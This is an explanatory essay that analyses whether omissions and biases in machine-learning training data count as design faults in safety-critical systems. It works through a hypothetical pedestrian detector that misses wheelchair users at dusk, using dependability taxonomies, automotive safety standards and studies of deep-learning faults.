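# Gaps and biases in training data as design faults in safety-critical machine learning

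## Safety-critical systems, learned components and faults

A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect recordings of the situations the component will meet, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the component until its outputs come close to those answers. If the collection has gaps, shows some situations far too often or contains wrong answers, the component can go wrong in those situations even though its program code is correct and nothing in it has broken. This is a nuisance in a photo-sorting app, but in a car or a ventilator it can injure someone. Engineers in safety-critical fields have long used the term "design fault" for a defect that enters a system while people are specifying, designing or building it. Applying the term to training data takes some care, because engineers developed the vocabulary around it for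 circuits and hand-written programs.

### Systems whose failure can hurt people

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. It lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, train protection and the emergency shutdown of reactors as examples. The report treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. The tolerable level depends on the use, so a military aircraft may carry more risk than the same aircraft in passenger service.

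Safety-critical systems can require very high reliability. The committee puts the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, or one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. It adds that critical software subsystems can have failure rates below one in a billion, whereas an image classifier that is wrong on 5 percent of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled pictures, is considered excellent. The comparison is loose because the share of pictures misclassified differs from a subsystem's failure rate, and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. If a classifier had an independent 5 percent chance of missing the pedestrian in each of seven pictures, it would miss the pedestrian in all seven less than once in a billion times. But successive pictures of one person in the same light are not independent, and if the training data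 lacked such people, the classifier's misses are likely to occur together.

### Perception, planning and training

Vehicles that drive or brake by themselves usually have separate components for perception and planning. The perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead who is moving left. The planning component chooses the vehicle's next movements from that description or, in some designs, directly from the sensor data. In a typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce, the perception subsystem contains eight computer-vision components. Other modules merge their outputs and locate the vehicle, and separate planners then work out the wider and the local trajectory. Engineers may build the planners with machine learning or with older path-planning methods. Ordinary driver assistance already uses learned components,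 and the National Academies mention collision warning and lane keeping as examples.

Perception components mostly come from supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the component ought to give. For a pedestrian detector, a human annotator draws a box around each person in an image and tags the box "pedestrian". The model itself is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's output departs from the label, so that a missed person, a wrong class or a misplaced box each raises the loss. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the average loss over all *n* examples:

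L(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x₁ for the first image, y₁ for its label, f(x₁; θ) for the model's output on that image, and ℓ for the loss on a single example.

In this formula, a kind of scene that is absent from the training set contributes no term to the sum, so training does not directly correct the model's behaviour on such scenes. A kind of scene that appears in ten of 100,000 images contributes only ten terms, and the algorithm can often lower the average more by improving on common scenes. The National Academies describe this tendency of learned models to make more mistakes in less common situations.

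A model can still give the right output for a scene missing from its training data, because models generalize from their examples to similar inputs. Machine learning depends on this, since nobody can photograph every possible street. But how far a model will generalize is hard to predict. The National Academies warn against trusting a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, but note that coverage is hard to define for camera images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

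### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering gives "fault", "error" and "failure" distinct meanings, although people use them more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual reference for the definitions is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew out of work that began with a joint committee of two computing societies in 1980.

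A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Correct service means doing what the system is for, so a system can comply with its written specification and still fail if the specification described that purpose badly. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The quoted words imply that someone has to decide which of an error's many causes to call the fault.

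A fault is dormant while it has no effect, and it can stay dormant for years. It becomes active when it produces an error, typically because a particular input or condition triggers it. Many errors never reach a component's output, since a second channel may supply the right value or the system may overwrite the wrong one before using it. If an error does reach the output, the component has failed, and its failure acts as a fault on any component that uses the output.

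The word "error" can be confusing here because machine-learning specialists use it for any wrong prediction, as in a model's "error rate". In the dependability vocabulary, a wrong output from a pedestrian detector is a failure of the detector, but an error within the car as a whole, which has not yet failed.

Avižienis and colleagues say "development fault" where others say "design fault", and the term covers every fault that arises between the first concept of a system and the decision that it has passed its acceptance tests. They also separate faults by whether anyone meant harm. Someone who adds doctored images to a training set so that the detector will later ignore people in a certain jacket introduces a malicious fault. Security researchers call this data poisoning. It requires defences against an adversary and is a different subject from the gaps and biases that well-meaning developers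 leave in their data.

### Operating limits, omissions and biases

Whether a training dataset has gaps depends on the conditions in which the system has to work, which engineers record as its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, defines this as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, including limits of environment, geography and time of day. The National Academies give the example of a system designed only for freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system needs no training images of dusk if it stays off then. In its guidance, the University of York therefore asks that the vehicle drive safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. That detection may itself rely on a learned component that makes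 mistakes.

Regulators have begun to ask for these limits in writing. A draft UN regulation on automated driving required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN forum approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call writing a complete description extremely challenging for complex real-world systems and say that the result is often incomplete. Developers cannot check a dataset against conditions missing from the description.

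An *omission* is a kind of situation that occurs in operation but not in the training data. A *bias* is a systematic difference between the training data and operation, in the proportions of situations or in the labels.

Training data has a bias in proportions when it contains the wrong mix of examples, even if every picture is genuine and every label is right. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then deploy in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. A bias in labels means that the labels are systematically wrong for some inputs, which can happen even when the mix is right. For example, annotators working from small, dim images might keep missing people in dark clothing. These mistakes are a bias because they are concentrated on one kind of input,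 whereas an annotator's occasional slip is only noise.

These defects need different repairs. If a dataset has too few images of a scene, engineers can collect more or give the existing ones a larger weight in the average loss. Reweighting cannot fix an omission because there are no examples to weight. A larger dataset does not correct biased labels if the same annotators label it under the same instructions.

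Developers may also deliberately make the proportions in training data differ from those in operation. The National Academies describe how developers can divide the operating conditions into scenarios and design the training set so that the model reaches a chosen accuracy in each. Such a set may well contain a far higher proportion of near-collisions than occurs on any real road, and the resulting system may well be safer because of it.

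### An invented example: a wheelchair user at dusk

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker builds a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The system has to work by day, at dusk and at night. The carmaker records its training data mainly during office hours, so daytime scenes make up a much larger share of the training set than of customers' driving. The set includes wheelchair users in daylight and people walking at dusk, but no wheelchair users at dusk. It therefore has both a bias in proportions and an omission.

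(Strictly, "operational design domain" is a borrowed term in this example. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle industry's standard scheme, leaves automatic emergency braking out of driving automation because the function intervenes only for a moment. The idea of stated operating conditions carries over without difficulty.)

The detector passes its tests because the test images come from the same recording drives as the training images. The cars go on sale, and the fault lies dormant for months. One evening, a wheelchair user crosses the road ahead of one of the cars. The camera image combines a low, seated outline with poor contrast, a combination that contributed nothing to the training loss. The error occurs when the network's score for "pedestrian" stays below the threshold for reporting a person. The detector fails when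 it then outputs a list of objects that omits the pedestrian.

The planning component has no defect of its own. Given a list without a pedestrian, it correctly computes that no braking is necessary. As the car gets closer, the person fills more of the image, the score rises above the threshold, and the planner commands full braking, but the car can no longer stop in time. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a timing failure because the system takes the right action too late.

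Whether the failure injures anyone depends on other circumstances, such as whether the driver brakes or the wheelchair user has already cleared the lane. The National Academies describe a case of late braking after misperception, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. However, a misperception alone does not indicate a gap in the training data.

Suppose instead that the recordings did include wheelchair users at dusk, but the annotators drew no boxes around them. Detector training commonly treats unmarked parts of an image as background, so the loss would rise whenever the model correctly found such a person. These biased labels are arguably worse than having no such images, because they train the detector to miss these people, whereas without the images its behaviour would depend on what carried over from other scenes.

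### Four means of dealing with faults

Avižienis and colleagues sort the available remedies into fault prevention, fault removal, fault tolerance and fault forecasting.

*Prevention* keeps faults from entering the system. The carmaker could have listed road users and light conditions before the first recording drive and set a minimum number of images for each combination. The National Academies propose a similar approach, in which designers specify the amount and properties of the training data for every scenario and every learned component.

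*Removal* reduces the number and severity of faults already present. Engineers test the detector, find the misses, trace them to the gap, add images and retrain. They then have to repeat the earlier tests, since a correction can introduce a new fault. This is a serious possibility with a learned component because retraining changes parameters that also affect the detector's output on every other scene.

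*Tolerance* means accepting that the fault may remain and trying to keep it from causing a failure of the whole system. A radar might register the wheelchair user that the camera component missed, or a run-time monitor might slow the car when an image looks unlike the training data. Such a backup helps only if it does not fail on the same input. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical channels can tolerate hardware faults that occur independently, but that development faults reliably activated by the same input require separate designs. A second camera network with a different design but the same training images would technically meet that requirement and could easily miss the same person.

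*Forecasting* estimates how many faults are present, how often they will become active, and what consequences they will have. For the carmaker, that means estimating how often wheelchair users cross at dusk, how often the detector misses them, and how many of those misses end in a collision.

Avižienis and colleagues argue that none of the four methods is reliable enough alone, because people carry them all out imperfectly. Removal and forecasting share a further weakness because both depend on coverage, the paper's term for how well the situations used in the analysis represent those the system will meet in service. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues judged that checking such assumptions precisely against reality requires knowledge of the technology and its intended use that "exceeds by far what is generally achievable".

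## Why a gap in training data can count as a design fault

Engineers mostly apply the words "fault", "error" and "failure" to circuits and program code, but nothing in the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues restricts them to those. The argument for extending them to training data has five premises:

1. A fault is whatever people judge to be the cause of an error, and that cause can lie in anything that shapes how a system behaves.
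2. Training data shapes how a learned component behaves, and developers choose the data before the system enters service.
3. The gap in question really does make the component go wrong.
4. The situation missing from the data is one that the system has to handle.
5. Someone should have supplied the examples, or else kept the system out of that situation.

If all five hold, the gap is a design fault.

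Few engineers would dispute that data can contain faults. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, paraphrases the company's first analysis: it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night. The running program reads a configuration file directly, which it does not do with a training set. But data arguably determines more of a learned component's behaviour than of a security program's, because the component's parameters come from training.

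Engineers have to show case by case that a gap causes the component to fail. A detector trained on wheelchair users in daylight and on walkers at dusk may well recognize a wheelchair user at dusk, in which case the gap is harmless. If it misses the person, the cause might instead be too little contrast in the camera image or a network too small for the task. Engineers can test whether the gap is responsible by adding the missing examples, retraining with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the detector misses fewer wheelchair users at dusk.

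The last two premises are about what ought to have happened, and most real disputes will probably be about them. For example, a new kind of cargo scooter might go on sale two years after a detector's release. Nobody could have photographed it during the original development, so it seems wrong to blame the developers for leaving it out. However, Avižienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a development process and include in it every modification made during a system's service life. If the carmaker learns about the scooters and neither retrains the detector nor warns anyone, the premise about what someone should have done becomes true at that later date.

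### Three cases in the 2004 taxonomy

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints. One of their examples is a program that fails to check the size of its input, which an attacker can exploit. They classify this flaw as a software fault that is developmental, internal, human-made, non-malicious, non-deliberate and permanent.

Gaps and biases in training data share most of these properties. They arise during development, before the system enters service. Their effect is inside the system boundary, unlike a burst of radiation from outside. They have a human cause because people chose, recorded and labelled the data. They are non-malicious as long as nobody intended harm. They are permanent in that the defect remains until someone retrains the component, even if its effects rarely appear.

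The cases differ in intent, and in whether someone did the wrong thing (a "commission fault" in the taxonomy) or failed to do the right one (an "omission fault"). The omission is the failure to act, and the missing images result from it.

| Case | Act | Intent | Result in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of wheelchair users at dusk | Omission fault: nobody planned the recordings | Non-deliberate (a mistake) | The situation is absent |
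| A manager cancelled the evening drives to save money | Omission fault: nobody made the recordings | Deliberate (a bad decision) | The situation is absent |
| Annotators tagged wheelchair users as "bicycle" | Commission fault: they gave wrong answers | Usually non-deliberate | The situation is present with wrong labels |

The kind of mistake a person makes does not always match the kind of flaw it leaves in the data. An engineer who wrongly deletes all dark images as "poor quality" leaves a gap, while forgetting to draw a box is an omission by the annotator that results in a wrong label.

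When training data lacks a situation because nobody thought of it, the fault is often in the specification. If the carmaker's list of required conditions omits wheelchair users at dusk, a dataset without them may still match the list perfectly. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, and they add that a description of the environment of use can itself contain omission faults. Engineers who test automated vehicles sometimes use "spec bug" for much the same thing, as Hollander (2025) does in *spec bugs*. Collecting the missing images repairs the detector, but the next dataset will probably have the same gap unless someone also amends the list.

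Cancelling the evening drives was a trade-off. According to Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate but non-malicious development faults generally come from attempts to preserve performance, make a system easier to use, or save money, and people often recognize them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Saving money was not necessarily a fault in itself. If the manager had also restricted the function to daylight, the dataset would have matched the operating conditions.

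A real case from medicine is harder to classify. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers compared scans of infected patients with a common set of chest scans that came from children, and that the resulting models told adults from children instead of detecting Covid. This could happen even if all the scans were genuine and correctly labelled. In the taxonomy's terms, the choice of control group looks like a commission fault resting on the unwarranted assumption that the two groups differed only in the disease. The data also lacked healthy adults, so the case combines an omission with a bias.

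### Dataset, weights or process

The training images normally stay on the carmaker's servers. The car carries only the network's trained parameters, most of which are called weights. One could therefore object that a gap in the dataset is not a fault in the car.

The weights produce the low score for the wheelchair user, so strictly speaking the fault in the car lies there. But engineers can rarely find the wrong numbers among millions and correct them by hand. Programmers face a milder version of this problem with compiled software. The machine code on the user's computer contains the defect, but they say the bug is in the source code because that is where they can understand and fix it. The dataset plays a similar role for a learned component.

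One fault can also lead to another. Avižienis and colleagues note that the chain from fault to failure can run through the creation or modification of a system. For example, if planners forget to include dusk, the recording schedule has a fault. That schedule leads to a gap in the dataset, and training on the dataset produces weights that give low scores to seated people in poor light.

Whether a gap in training data counts as an internal fault depends on where one draws the system boundary. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes the training data in the "ML system" that engineers must argue is safe, along with the model, its architecture and any later processing of its outputs. If one draws the boundary around the car instead, the dataset belongs to what Avižienis and colleagues call the development environment, from which faults can enter the system.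 Either way, the dataset is usually the most useful place to locate the fault, because engineers can inspect and repair it. When the same gap recurs across datasets, the process used to record the data needs to be repaired.

Carmakers may also buy datasets or start from someone else's trained models. Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components can contain unknown faults and that their specifications may be incomplete or wrong. The warning also applies to a purchased dataset whose seller does not say what times of day it was recorded.

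### From a limit in the data to a hazard

Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, adapts the chain of fault, error and failure to learned components. In his version, the chain begins with a limitation in the training data or the model's architecture. The data may be limited because developers knew too little about the inputs the system would receive, or because operating conditions shifted from those in the data.

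The limitation leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, which is a weakness on certain inputs. In the dusk example, the network gives seated figures scores that are too low in poor light. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as a wheelchair user crossing the road at dusk. The model then produces an erroneous output, a list of objects that omits the pedestrian.

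A further processing step may still prevent harm. It can suppress the model's output when the input looks unlike the training data, compare the output with a second calculation, or check whether the output is physically plausible. For instance, a pedestrian who was 30 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished. Burton speaks of a safety-related failure only if this step does not compensate enough for the erroneous output, which can then lead to an unsafe action. In the example, the car fails to brake and endangers the person in the road.

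In the 2004 vocabulary, the insufficiency is a dormant fault and the triggering condition is the input that activates it. Burton's model adds an earlier step, in which limits of the data produce the insufficiency. This lets engineers intervene at design time, by supplying better data or measuring the insufficiency that remains, and during operation, by keeping a wrong output from becoming an unsafe action. They can also trace a failure found in testing back to the limitation behind it, although Burton warns that learned models are hard to explain, which restricts this kind of analysis.

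Burton also sets out how engineers can state what "safe" means for such a system. He writes the requirement as a contract:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the ML system's output for input i. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output fulfils the guarantee. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee. Burton asks developers to define what makes something a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misses it can tolerate. Since nobody can prove the contract for every possible input, he replaces it with a probability:

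P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system fulfils its guarantee.

A detector can pass this test despite a gap in its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 out of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians involve a wheelchair user at dusk, and that a detector misses both of them and three other people. It fulfils its guarantee in 99.95 percent of encounters, so it would pass a criterion of 99.9 percent despite missing every wheelchair user at dusk. But Burton's possible guarantees also include constraints on how failures are spread across inputs, such as equal error rates for different classes. The same detector would fail such a requirement if the requirement treated wheelchair users at dusk as a class. Whether the detector passes therefore depends on how finely the requirements divide up the operating conditions.

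### What developers count as a fault

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered networks, the usual technique for camera images. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) defines a deep-learning fault in terms close to the five premises. Under this definition, a fault occurs when a component's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human mistake during development and training. One of the paper's examples of such a component is an object detector in a self-driving car.

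Humbatova and colleagues' definition is slightly narrower than the 2004 taxonomy if "mistake" is read strictly. Avižienis and colleagues define a mistake as an unintended action of which the person is not aware, and a bad decision as an intended action that is wrong. The manager who cancelled the evening drives made a bad decision, and it would be odd if the resulting gap didn't count as a fault for that reason. Humbatova and colleagues probably mean "mistake" in the everyday sense, which covers both.

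To find out which faults occur in practice, a research team examined 1,059 artefacts from developers who used three popular deep-learning toolkits: 477 discussions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 271 problem reports and proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 311 recorded code changes. At least two researchers examined each artefact and named the underlying cause. The team then interviewed 10 researchers and 10 practitioners, and grouped the causes into a taxonomy with 92 specific faults.

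The two kinds of source gave very different pictures of training data. Of the 149 relevant artefacts, only 2 concerned its quality, compared with 60 of the 226 relevant passages from the interviews. The main complaints were:

| Fault | Artefacts | Interview passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Unbalanced data, with some classes underrepresented | 0 | 11 |
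| Low-quality data, such as missing pieces or unrelated images | 0 | 11 |

Humbatova and colleagues expected this difference for training problems in general, because developers usually cannot solve them by asking on Stack Overflow. Developers can ask about a specific crash, but a training set without dusk scenes may not produce an error message. The interview format may also have contributed, because after an open question about problems and bugs, the interviewers asked about several topics by name, including training data.

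The team then surveyed another 21 developers and researchers. Ninety-five percent had encountered training data faults, more than any other category. Among those who rated these faults, 61 percent called them critical and 78 percent said finding and fixing them took high effort. Both shares were the highest of any category.

This is decent evidence that people who build learned components regard defective data as a fault and find it expensive. It is weak evidence of how often such faults injure anyone, because the groups were small, their work ranged from finance to medical imaging, and a passage in an interview isn't a record of an accident. The category "Not enough training data" also combines datasets that are too small overall with ones that lack a particular situation.

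### A functional insufficiency

Car-safety engineers might object that a detector has not malfunctioned when it misses wheelchair users at dusk. Burton explains that functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles deal with malfunctions, which engineers typically understand as random hardware faults and systematic errors in the system, hardware or software. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it requires numerical acceptance criteria. Under this distinction, the detector is working as built, but its performance is insufficient.

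There are good practical reasons to treat a trained model separately from the software that trains and runs it. Established methods for safe software can catch defects in that software, such as divisions by zero, but Burton considers them poorly suited to weaknesses in the model itself, including those caused by unsuitable training data.

However, the standard's vocabulary is compatible with the term "design fault". An insufficiency is a weakness in the model, and calling it a design fault adds an explanation of how it got there. Burton builds his account of insufficiencies on the fault model of Avižienis and colleagues, and Humbatova and colleagues refer to an earlier version of ISO 21448 to explain what they mean by inadequate behaviour. Insufficiencies that also meet their second condition, a human mistake, are development faults.

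The terms "insufficiency" and "data fault" apply to different sets of cases. In dense fog, a camera may record no trace of a pedestrian, and more foggy training images would not help. The component is insufficient for fog, but any design fault lies in the choice of sensor or in letting the system operate in fog, not in the training data. Calling every insufficiency a data fault would lead engineers to collect more images in cases where they need another sensor, such as radar.

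### The missing specification

A more fundamental objection is that it may be unclear what counts as a wrong output. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) compares two software functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description refers to the relevant part of the tax code, so another developer can check the result. The other transcribes recorded speech, and its description states that purpose but leaves unclear when an implementation would be correct or good enough. Kästner argues that developers use machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions.

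Without a specification, he continues, developers can no longer say whether a component is correct. They can only evaluate whether it works well enough, on average over some test data or in a particular system. They expect some wrong answers and have to design the rest of the system to tolerate them. On this reasoning, a wrong prediction is not a bug in the usual sense, since it violates no specification.

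Even specialists use the word "bug" differently. In a research post, DeepMind (2019) described methods for finding and eliminating "bugs" in learned models, and stressed that developers need acceptable performance in the worst case as well as on average. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that what counts as a bug depends on context and on who has the power to decide. This seems right, and it applies to ordinary software too.

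The 2004 definitions already answer part of the objection, because Avižienis and colleagues define failure by a system's purpose. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Shaw similarly argues that software engineers should aim for fitness for purpose and settle for "sufficient correctness" in most applications. In her view, engineers who give up on formal correctness must then decide how much confidence each important property of a system requires.

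Kästner qualifies his own point by adding that comprehensive and formal specifications are rare in conventional software, and that engineers routinely work with missing or vague ones. If a fault required a complete specification, most ordinary programs could not have faults either.

In my reading of the dispute, the strongest reply can't rest on definitions alone, because Kästner's point applies to single predictions, whereas the claim about training data applies to a pattern of wrong predictions and the dataset behind it. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible arrangement of pixels, but a carmaker can specify that the detector must work at dusk and that the training set must contain a stated number of wheelchair users in that light. Anyone can then check the dataset against that requirement.

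Data requirements are still hard to specify, according to Heyn, Mao and colleagues in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the field still needs a systematic process for machine-learning requirements. There is also no general rule for how many images are enough. Kästner's objection therefore still holds for isolated misses. One missed walking adult at noon, within the detector's accepted error rate, is not by itself a sign of a fault in the data. Repeated misses of wheelchair users at dusk, together with a training set that contains none, are much better evidence.

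### What changes with the label

How a team classifies a miss affects what it does next. If the engineers treat the miss as an ordinary bug, they may add that one image, retrain, and close the report once the detector finds the person, even though it might still miss the next wheelchair user. If they treat it as part of an expected error rate, they may do nothing, because two misses in 10,000 encounters barely change the average.

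Calling a miss a "functional insufficiency" leads a team to search for other triggering conditions and estimate the remaining risk. The team may also find it easier to consider narrower operating conditions. Burton expects that for many applications, nobody will be able to make a convincing safety argument without restricting what the learned component has to do. If the team also calls the miss a "design fault", it is led back to the recording plan, the labelling instructions and the budget, where it can keep the same gap out of the next dataset. The team needs to do both kinds of work, and can use both terms.

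Classifying a gap as a design fault can also affect who has to answer for an injury. Avižienis and colleagues separate accidental faults from those caused by a lack of professional competence, whether in a person or an organization. They expect that when people are hurt, a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which kind of fault it was. The investigators would then need to know why the gap exists. If they find no dusk images, they cannot tell from the dataset alone whether the planners forgot about dusk or a manager cancelled the drives, so the carmaker would have to keep a record of the decision.

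## How these faults differ from conventional software faults

Like a programming mistake, a gap in training data does not come from wear. A brake pad thins at a rate that depends on the car and its driver, so pads fail at different times. But if a carmaker installs the same faulty program or trained network in 200,000 cars, every car has the fault on the day of sale and will go wrong in the same way on the same input. Engineers call such faults systematic, and adding a second copy of the component does not protect against them.

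Faults in learned components cause failures similar to those caused by conventional software faults. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a fault in a learned component can only lead to an incorrect output for some input, and that most software failures take the same form. They conclude that engineers can analyse the consequences with existing methods. Some apparent neural-network faults are actually conventional software faults. For example, if a connection between two artificial neurons changes at random while a car is driving, the defect may lie in the software that runs the network.

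Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a very low failure rate is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns. In conventional software, engineers can eliminate every error on inputs they know about, so each failed test is serious, whatever the level of risk. A learned component has systematic faults, like software, but also a standing error rate, which safety engineers are used to accepting only in hardware.

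### A braking rule with a typing mistake

Suppose that the planner in the invented car does have a defect this time. Its requirement is to brake fully, at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, if the car would reach an object in its path within 1.5 seconds. The programmer typed 60 instead of 80:

if 10 ≤ speed ≤ 60 and distance / closing speed < 1.5, then brake

At 70 km/h, the car does not brake. The detector that supplies the objects still has its gap for wheelchair users at dusk.

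### What engineers check the component against

A reviewer can find a mistyped number in conventional code by comparing it with the number in the specification. Safety engineering relies on such comparisons. In the usual process, the V model, engineers refine system requirements into component requirements and then into code, and afterwards check each level against the one above it. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 assumes every component has a complete specification, and that using a training set instead violates this assumption.

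Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, called training data "de facto requirements" and asked how anyone could know that it was complete. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that each component in traditional design has a written functional specification, whereas "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". The committee adds that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right response to an input between two training examples lies between their labels.

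If the training data were the whole specification, the dusk gap could hardly count as a fault, since the network would do everything its specification required. Even a network that ignored wheelchair users because annotators had left them unmarked would be correct. Training can't also serve as a check on the model, because it produces a model that is, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, "correct by construction" for its examples, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm.

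They also deny that a training set can adequately replace a specification. A written requirement applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones that perhaps nobody has tested, such as a speed of 73 km/h, whereas a set of images defines the right answer only for those images. Training data is probably best called an *implicit* specification, because it shapes the component's behaviour without giving engineers a statement of what the component must do. The National Academies' own remedy, written requirements for the data, is consistent with this view.

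Some requirements for a detector can still be written down. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all suitably connected, is a pedestrian. They add that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. It also has what they call a grounding problem, because a program that checks it would first need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian".

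Another of their proposals would do more for the invented carmaker. An *invariant* is a change to the input that should leave the output as it was:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the detector and g is the change, such as moving a person to another part of the image or altering the light. If g turns noon into dusk, the detector must find at dusk everyone it finds at noon. Engineers could find the gap this way without thinking of wheelchair users at dusk, provided they had a daylight picture of a wheelchair user. However, the test depends on how realistic the artificial dusk is, and it can't reveal failures involving people whom the detector also misses at noon.

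### Where the fault is and what triggers it

The fault in the braking rule is one number in one line, whereas the detector's fault lies somewhere in its weights. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this still some way from the understanding that a safety argument needs. Findings about one network may also be useless for its successor, because a slightly different training set can produce a very different internal structure.

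Engineers can at least narrow the search. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a tool that ranks the weights in one layer by two measures. One is how strongly the loss responds to a change in the weight, and the other is how large a signal the weight passes on. The tool computes both for images that the network gets wrong and again for images that it gets right. It then selects

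(B_failed ∩ F_failed) \ (B_passed ∩ F_passed)

where B and F are the sets of top-ranked weights on the first and the second measure. In other words, it keeps the weights that rank high on both measures for the failures, and drops any that also rank high on both for the successes. In the settings that the paper lists, this left between 16 and 309 weights. These are suspects, and none of them is wrong in the sense that "60" is wrong.

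The typing mistake makes the rule fail above 60 and up to 80 km/h, so a single test at 70 exposes it. Nobody can draw such exact limits for the detector. Its score for a seated figure may fall with fading light, distance, dark clothing or a cluttered background, and the decline need not be steady. Bloomfield and Rushby describe image changes that are too small for a person to notice but drastically change a classifier's output. Koopman and Wagner warned that people's sense of what is "almost the same" does not necessarily predict how a learned component will respond. If the detector finds a wheelchair user in one dusk picture, engineers therefore cannot assume that it will find the same person in the next.

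Hand-written programs can also fail erratically. Koopman and Wagner report on a project that stress-tested autonomous vehicle software with combinations of valid and invalid inputs. It uncovered failures when clocks ran backwards, when memory ran out, and when two processes changed the same list at the same time. Such testing commonly found defects that extensive field tests had missed. Unlike with faults in training data, once engineers have found such a fault, they can usually identify its trigger by reading the code.

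### What reviews and coverage measures can reveal

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki tried to establish how much of the established toolbox carries over. They worked through the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, whose software part specifies 75 techniques, and assessed in detail the 34 that apply to single components. They put each into one of three categories:

- *Directly applicable.* Most of these techniques treat the component as a black box, such as tests at boundary values. Deliberate fault injection also qualifies, since engineers can break a network's links or change its weights at random.
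- *Applicable after adaptation.* In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers go through an implementation by hand, which they cannot do with a neural network as it stands.
- *Not applicable.* The ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model.

About 40 percent of the 34 techniques fell into the last category, and the proportion was similar among the recommended techniques alone. Many techniques that the standard highly recommends carried over directly, but mostly at the lower of its four risk levels.

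A year later, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software requirements again, this time counting 83 methods, and calculated what share of the methods remains usable when a component lacks a specification or people cannot interpret its workings. They weighted each method 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. Their score is the combined weight of the usable methods divided by the combined weight of all methods, averaged over the four risk levels. Verification here means examining the design and implementation, and testing means running the component.

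| Component | Verification | Testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural-network detector largely lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that case, but its score can hardly exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of verification and half of testing would remain.

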